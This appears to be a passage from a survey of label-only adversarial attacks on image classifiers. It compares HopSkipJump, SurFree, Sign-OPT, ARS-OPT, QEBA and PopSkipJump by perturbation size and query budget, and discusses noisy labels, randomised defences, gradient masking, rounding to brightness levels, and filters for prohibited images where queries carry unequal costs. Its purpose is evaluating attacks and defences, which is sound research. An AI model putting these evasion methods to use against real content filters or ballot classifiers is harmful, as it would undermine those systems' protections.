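In the tests by Ma, Xu and colleagues, the Triangle Attack's ranking depended on the query budget. After 2,000 queries on ViT, its mean perturbation was 12.1, far smaller than HopSkipJump's 19.4 and SurFree's 19.0. After 10,000 queries it had improved only to 10.1, while the other two had reached 5.6 and 6.3. On all eight networks, its mean after 10,000 queries was the largest of any attack tested.

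### Curved paths and accelerated ray search

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) describes label-only attacks by two choices. The search path can be straight, as in HopSkipJump, or curved, as in SurFree, and the attacker can pick the path at random or use queries to find a better one.

CGBA, by Reza and colleagues, combines SurFree's curved path with an estimated normal. Xu and colleagues ran a variant, CGBA-H, with directions from a subspace.

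Ray search starts from the original image instead of the boundary and looks for the direction in which the label first changes at the shortest distance. Sign-OPT tilts the current direction slightly and queries the image at the old distance along the new direction. If that image is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction, so a single label shows whether the tilt helped. Sign-OPT combines many such labels to estimate how to turn the direction.

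ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, uses momentum to speed up this search. It keeps a running record of earlier updates and makes its next estimate at a direction further along their trend. Xu and colleagues prove that the excess distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealised version of the attack and assumes the distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which may not be true for a real network.

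The table gives their mean L2 distances on 1,000 ImageNet images. ARS-OPT-S is ARS-OPT with directions drawn from a subspace of 56 by 56 pixels in three colour channels. The HopSkipJump and SurFree distances are the same as in the paper by Ma, Xu and colleagues, so they aren't an independent test.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
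|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 / 11.7 | 45.9 / 10.6 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| SurFree | 38.5 / 13.8 | 34.3 / 13.1 | 23.2 | 18.7 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 / 8.8 | 53.4 / 9.9 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 / 9.3 | 41.9 / 7.2 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| QEBA (subspace) | 16.5 / 3.7 | 31.1 / 7.0 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| CGBA-H (subspace) | 15.1 / 4.1 | 29.2 / 7.8 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| ARS-OPT-S (subspace) | 25.0 / 3.9 | 23.0 / 4.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

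After 10,000 queries in the untargeted tests, HopSkipJump's mean L2 perturbation is about 3 times as large as that of ARS-OPT-S on Inception-v4 and 2.7 times as large on Swin. SurFree's is 3.5 times as large on Inception-v4 and 3.3 times on Swin. After 20,000 queries in the targeted tests, the ratios on Inception-v4 and Swin are 2.6 and 3.4 for HopSkipJump, and 3.1 and 4.9 for SurFree.

CGBA-H's advantage depends more on the network. After 10,000 untargeted queries, HopSkipJump's mean perturbation is 2.8 times CGBA-H's on Inception-v4 but 1.4 times on Swin. For SurFree, the ratios are 3.4 and 1.7.

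These ratios may overstate the newer attacks' advantage because of the settings used for HopSkipJump. If HopSkipJump's 2021 mean of 8.9 on Inception-v4 is the fairer baseline, the ratio of its mean to that of ARS-OPT-S falls from 3 to 2.3. ARS-OPT without a subspace would then have no advantage over HopSkipJump in that test.

Most of the improvement on Inception-v4 comes from the subspace. QEBA, a 2020 attack that restricts HopSkipJump to a subspace, still has the smallest untargeted mean in the table after 10,000 queries. The curved path adds little. CGBA-H is about 9% ahead of QEBA after 2,000 queries and 12% behind it after 10,000. SurFree searches a similar curve but chooses its plane at random, and ends far behind both. The direction estimate and the subspace therefore seem to matter more than the shape of the path, although the attacks also differ in other ways.

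Acceleration helps more on Swin and in targeted attacks. Without a subspace, ARS-OPT is slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries in the untargeted test on Inception-v4, but in the targeted test on Swin it reduces the mean L2 perturbation from Sign-OPT's 20.0 to 7.0.

Access to substitute networks improves the early results further. With gradients from two substitutes, a version of ARS-OPT reached a mean of 9.9 on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, compared with 15.1 for CGBA-H. After 10,000 queries, the ARS-OPT version had a mean of 3.1, not far below QEBA's 3.7.

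### Attacks that use a different distance

RayS, *ADBA* (2024) and the GuidedRay attack by Yuan and colleagues minimise the largest change to any single pixel value, so their results do not belong in an L2 ranking. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested RayS and ADBA alongside SurFree on 40-by-50-pixel images of ballot bubbles. SurFree had to stay within an L2 distance of 2, while RayS and ADBA could change every pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, which can add up to an L2 distance of 2.8.

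## When do the attacks stall or mislead?

Almost all the distances so far come from tests in which the classifier always gives the same image the same label and accepts exact pixel values, and every query counts equally. If one of these conditions fails, an attack can stall, or an evaluator can misread the distance it reports. Even when all three hold, the result depends on the adversarial image the attack starts from.

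### Starting points

An attack that follows the boundary in small steps usually ends in the first local minimum it reaches. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and found two minima at similar distances from the original, but so small a sample gives little evidence of how much an unlucky start can increase the final distance.

*BOSH* (2019) reports a larger test, again on a single MNIST image, with about 400 random starting points. Sign-OPT, the label-only ray search, reached final L2 distances between 1.36 and 1.55, so the worst start gave a perturbation 14% larger than the best. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack depended less on where it started.

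If an attack is restarted several times and the best result is kept, the runs have to share the query budget. In the MNIST tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump's median distance was 1.67 after 5,000 queries and 1.48 after 20,000. Four runs of 5,000 queries therefore match one run of 20,000 only if the best of the four is 11% below the 5,000-query median. In the *BOSH* experiment, the best start was only about 7% below the middle of the range. On ImageNet, the best of four short runs would have to be 63% below the typical short run to match one long run. Restarts make sense after an attack has converged, but few published runs on photographs have converged.

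The starting image can also determine which wrong label the attack ends with. Maho and colleagues saw QEBA keep the label of its random start, so the attack was nominally untargeted but in practice searched for only one of the 999 wrong classes. This restriction can lead to a much larger perturbation. On ImageNet after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 0.84 in untargeted attacks and 10.95 in targeted ones. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the targeted runs started from a photograph of a randomly chosen class, while a class that the network assigns to a noisy version of the original may be closer. An evaluator can detect the problem by recording the label at each update. If the label never changes and the distance stays large, a start with a different label is worth trying.

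Chen and colleagues warned that targeted attacks can get stuck in bad local minima. The attacker cannot change the target label but can start from a different image of that class. Published comparisons start every attack from the same image, which makes the ranking fair but does not show how much smaller each attack's perturbation would be with a better starting image.

### One wrong label in a binary search

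A binary search relies on every answer being correct. Suppose the original is at position 0 on a line, the current adversarial image is at 1, and the boundary is at 0.3. The first query, at 0.5, should return an adversarial label. If the classifier returns the original label by mistake, the search discards the half that contains the boundary. Every later query is adversarial, so the search converges to 0.5 instead of 0.3, which leaves a much larger perturbation than necessary.

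An error in the second query does more harm. The image at 0.25 has the original label, but if the query wrongly marks it as adversarial, the search continues between 0 and 0.25 and ends at 0.25, so the attack keeps an image with the original label as its best adversarial example.

In both cases, HopSkipJump's next step fails because the direction it estimates is random. Its tiny perturbations cannot reach the boundary from 0.25 or 0.5, so any differences between their labels come from the noise.

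If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one error occurs in 54% of HopSkipJump's binary searches on MNIST, which take 15 queries each, and in 74% of those on ImageNet, which take 26. The share is lower if the classifier replaces the correct label with a random other one, because an adversarial image then usually gets another wrong label and still counts as adversarial. Errors late in a search do little damage because the remaining interval is already short.

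The direction estimate tolerates noise better. When 5% of the labels are wrong, the useful part of the average shrinks by a factor of 0.9, and the attack needs 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. When 10% are wrong, it needs 1.56 times as many.

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) changed a fixed share of the labels at random on MNIST and measured the effect. They also tested HopSkipJump with a majority vote over three repeats of each query, and their own attack, PopSkipJump.

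| Median perturbation on MNIST | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% wrong | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% wrong | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

These values are far below the L2 distances of about 1.5 that HopSkipJump reaches elsewhere on MNIST, so they must be on a different scale, and only their ratios are useful. HopSkipJump's perturbation was nearly four times as large with 5% wrong labels and six times as large with 10%. The medians also vary by chance. In the first row, which has no noise, three votes always agree and cannot improve the attack, yet the result differs by 0.001.

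Voting reduces the error rate per point from 5% to 0.7%, but only from 10% to 2.8%. At 2.8%, about a third of the 15-query searches still contain an error. Voting also triples the number of queries at every point, including points where the label was never in doubt.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes the probability of the original label rises along the line in an S-shaped curve, and after each answer it updates its estimates of the curve's centre and steepness and of the general noise level. It uses these estimates to calculate how many perturbations it needs for the next direction estimate to be as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise. When 5% or 10% of labels were wrong, it used about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump, and less than half as many as the version with three votes.

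Noise can also make an attack look more successful than it is, because a single wrong label can set the smallest recorded distance. With 5% wrong labels, an attacker who repeatedly submitted the unchanged original would get a wrong label after 20 queries on average, and the recorded distance would be zero. At the same error rate, if none of SurFree's six test angles is adversarial, there is a 26% chance that at least one appears to be, and the attack then accepts a false improvement. Maho and colleagues tested SurFree only on networks with fixed labels, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. To avoid false successes, an evaluator has to submit the final image many times and report how often its label is wrong.

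### Classifiers that are random on purpose

Some defences deliberately introduce randomness, for example by adding noise to the image, cropping and resizing it at random, or switching off random parts of the network. HopSkipJump fails when 5% of the labels are wrong. Brendel and colleagues had expected label-only attacks to cope with such randomness better than attacks that use scores, which was too optimistic for at least this attack.

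Where label noise occurs matters as much as how much of it there is. In region-based classification, the defender draws random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each with an ordinary network and returns the majority label. The vote is clear and the label reliable far from the boundary, but near it the vote is almost even and repeated queries can return different labels. A binary search therefore gets its early steps right and errs only at the end, inside a narrow band where an error adds little to the distance.

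But HopSkipJump needs that last part of the search to place its perturbations. Chen and colleagues found that the attack became unstable on region-based classification, so they raised the search threshold to 0.01 of the line. The new threshold is about 220 times the usual value on MNIST and shortens the search from 15 queries to seven. In programs that scale the perturbations with the threshold, it also lengthens them from 0.13% of the distance to 28%, so many of them reach past the uncertain band and return reliable labels. With this change, HopSkipJump converged only slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

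Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran PopSkipJump on several randomised defences and found that it did as well as HopSkipJump on the same networks without the defence. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. For the defences they tested, this result replaces the older advice that such attacks fail on randomised classifiers.

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) analyses a later defense, which injects noise into the network's hidden layers. Because of this noise, repeated binary searches along the same direction find different distances, and the distribution of those distances has no closed formula. PopSkipJump's S-shaped curve might describe the noise well enough, but the 2021 experiments cannot show that.

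### Masked gradients or a boundary that has moved

A defence can make a gradient attack fail by hiding the gradient and leaving the boundary where it was, or by moving the boundary farther from the images. Only the second makes the classifier more robust.

Defensive distillation mostly hides the gradient without changing the labels. During training, it divides all class scores by a constant T, called the temperature. Setting T back to 1 for use makes the scores T times as large. With two classes and T = 20, a score difference of 1 after this division gives probabilities of 73% and 27% during training. In use, the difference is 20, and the smaller probability is about two in a billion. This removes the gradient, but every label stays the same because multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change which is largest. Gradient attacks regain almost their full success rate if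 they use the scores instead of the probabilities.

The Boundary Attack found larger distances on distilled networks, so distillation may also have moved the boundary a little, especially on CIFAR-10, where the median L2 distance rose from 0.13 to 0.20. But a perturbation of 0.20 still changes a typical pixel value by less than one brightness level out of 255, so the network is hardly robust.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on three defences for MNIST. They measured some results by L2 distance and others by the largest change to any pixel, for which they ran a separate version of the attack.

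| Defence | Limit on the perturbation | Queries | HopSkipJump's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | L2 distance 3.0 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Defensive distillation | largest change 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | largest change 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| Region-based classification | L2 distance 3.0 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Region-based classification | largest change 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
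| Adversarial training | largest change 0.3 | 50,000 | 11% |

Adversarial training is the only one of the three defenses that withstood the attack. After 50,000 queries, the network still classified 87.58% of the perturbed digits correctly. The Basic Iterative Method, a gradient attack, succeeded on only 7.4%, so hidden gradients cannot be the main reason for the low success rate. Training moved the decision boundary farther from the digits, at least for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The success rate does not establish the L2 distance to the boundary, because a network can resist small changes to every pixel and still be vulnerable to larger changes to a few.

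A weak gradient attack is the simpler explanation for HopSkipJump's slightly higher rate. The difference could also be a sign of some masking, since an attack with the gradient should normally do better. Chen and colleagues note that the remaining accuracy is close to what the best gradient attacks on this network left.

A slow attack can make the boundary look farther away than it is. Chen and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack produced no adversarial examples on the defended networks within 1,000 queries. The attack starts from an adversarial image, so they presumably mean none within the distances they plotted. With enough queries, it matched the other attacks in L2 distance. They attribute the early failure to its random walk, which they say handles uncertain or uneven boundaries poorly. But the attack also made little progress in 1,000 queries on their undefended MNIST network,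 so its slow start, rather than the defences, explains much of the failure.

The definition of success can also make results misleading. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a classifier could weaken label-only attacks by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low. This would put a strip of "unknown" answers between the classes. If the evaluator counts "unknown" as a success, the attack will stop at the near edge of the strip, and the distance will measure only how easily the classifier can be made to abstain. If only a wrong class counts, the distance is larger. Brendel and colleagues counted "None" as adversarial when they attacked Clarifai's commercial models, so their distances for those models are not directly comparable with those for ImageNet networks, which always name a class.

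### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Saving an adversarial photograph in an ordinary image file can erase the whole perturbation if it is small enough. At the converged Boundary Attack's median distance of about 0.12 on ResNet-50, the typical change per value is

255 × 0.12 / √150,528 = 0.08 brightness levels.

Rounding to the nearest level removes any change smaller than half a level, and half a level is more than six times the typical change here. If the changes are normally distributed, we would expect none of the 150,528 to survive rounding. The saved file is then identical to the original photograph and gets the original label.

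The table below applies the same assumption to other distances. The 0.50 row is an illustration, and the three larger distances are HopSkipJump's untargeted medians after 20,000, 5,000 and 1,000 queries. The last column shows how far the rounded image still moves in the direction of the perturbation, as a share of the intended distance.

| L2 distance before rounding | Typical change in levels | Values that still differ | L2 distance after rounding | Movement kept |
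|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 13% | 0.55 | 76% |
| 0.84 | 0.55 | 37% | 0.94 | 99% |
| 2.30 | 1.5 | 74% | 2.34 | 100% |
| 9.75 | 6.4 | 94% | 9.76 | 100% |

At a distance of 0.50, rounding makes the perturbation larger but less effective. It removes most small changes and increases the rest to a full level. At distances of about 0.8 or more, the perturbation keeps its direction, and rounding only adds random noise with an L2 length of about 0.44.

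Even this noise can change the label, because HopSkipJump's final image lies almost exactly on the boundary. A random shift from there lands on the original image's side about half the time. But the shift along the normal is typically only 0.001, so an image 0.003 beyond the boundary would almost always keep its adversarial label. The extra distance is negligible compared with a perturbation of 9.75.

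The problem is less severe for small images. A distance of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 changes a typical value by 0.6 levels, and a distance of 1.48 on MNIST changes it by 13 levels. When Chen and colleagues convert their own distances, they round the typical change up to the next whole level. This hides the problem on ImageNet, where a change of 0.08 levels would appear as 1.

Rounding causes more trouble if the classifier accepts only image files, because it then affects every query, not just the result. At distance 10 from an ImageNet photograph, HopSkipJump's formula gives perturbations of about 0.00004 levels per value. After rounding, the images in a batch would differ from one another in only a few values, and rounding would have moved them all off the boundary by the same, much larger amount. Their labels would nearly always agree, so the batch would provide no information about the normal.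 SurFree's tests make much larger changes. At the same distance, a test at 10 degrees changes a typical value by about 1.1 levels, and most of that change survives rounding.

In the Clarifai tests by Brendel and colleagues, the perturbations of the easiest pictures also come to about 0.08 levels per value. A rounded file can have a perturbation this small only if about 195 of its 30,000 values differ by one level and the rest do not change. Brendel and colleagues do not say whether they rounded the images. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by rounding the final image, as Carlini and Wagner did, then querying the model again with the rounded image and reporting its distance from the original.

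### When some queries cost more than others

Every ranking so far counts queries as if they all cost the same. Salmani and colleagues consider services where this is wrong, such as a filter that looks for prohibited images. A query that the filter recognises as prohibited may lead to a review or a penalty, while one that passes has no such consequence. They define

total cost = c* × (queries with the original label) + (all other queries),

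where c* is the cost of a query with the original label relative to any other. Counting queries in the usual way means setting c* to 1.

About half of HopSkipJump's queries return the original label, because its perturbations and binary searches fall on both sides of the boundary. An average query therefore uses (c* + 1)/2 of the budget. At a cost ratio c* of 1,000, a budget of 250,000 covers only about 500 queries. High cost ratios thus limit the comparison to small numbers of queries, where SurFree does best.

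Salmani and colleagues also propose attacks adapted to unequal costs, but the unmodified attacks are enough to show the effect on the ranking. The table gives the unmodified attacks' median L2 distances over 500 ImageNet photographs. The query counts are estimates that assume half of the queries receive the original label.

| c* | Total cost | Estimated queries | ResNet-50, HopSkipJump | ResNet-50, SurFree | ViT-B/32, HopSkipJump | ViT-B/32, SurFree |
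|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 2.24 | 4.09 | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 5.19 | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 4.66 | 5.21 | 4.21 | 5.13 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 | 17.49 | 22.46 | 16.12 |

On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump has the smaller median perturbation at cost ratios up to 100, and SurFree has the smaller one at 1,000. The estimated query counts explain most of this change. HopSkipJump's median of 2.77 with about 5,000 queries is close to the 2.30 that Chen and colleagues measured with 5,000, and SurFree's lead at about 500 queries agrees with the tests by Maho and colleagues.

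SurFree's queries often return the original label, and those queries use more of the budget. When SurFree gives up on a direction, all six of its tests have returned that label, and so did six of the eight queries in the worked example of a successful search. If three quarters of its queries do so, the budget in the last row allows SurFree only about 330 queries, compared with 500 for HopSkipJump, yet SurFree still reaches the smaller distance. Salmani and colleagues got this result even though they drew SurFree's directions from frequencies of the whole image, which worked less well in SurFree's original tests than the usual 8 by 8 blocks.

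The results for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, are hard to believe. HopSkipJump's median is 18.3 with roughly 6,700 queries but 4.21 with roughly 3,000, even though an attack cannot get worse with more queries. The SurFree columns show no such jump. HopSkipJump probably ran with different settings or starting images at the two lower cost ratios, so SurFree's large lead in those rows is weak evidence.

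Counting only the heavily weighted queries would mislead in a different way. Salmani and colleagues describe an earlier attack that makes about a million lightly weighted queries for every 100 heavily weighted ones, which looks efficient only if the lightly weighted ones count for nothing. An evaluator who runs the classifier on their own computer has no reason to weight queries differently, because each one takes the same computation whatever label comes back.
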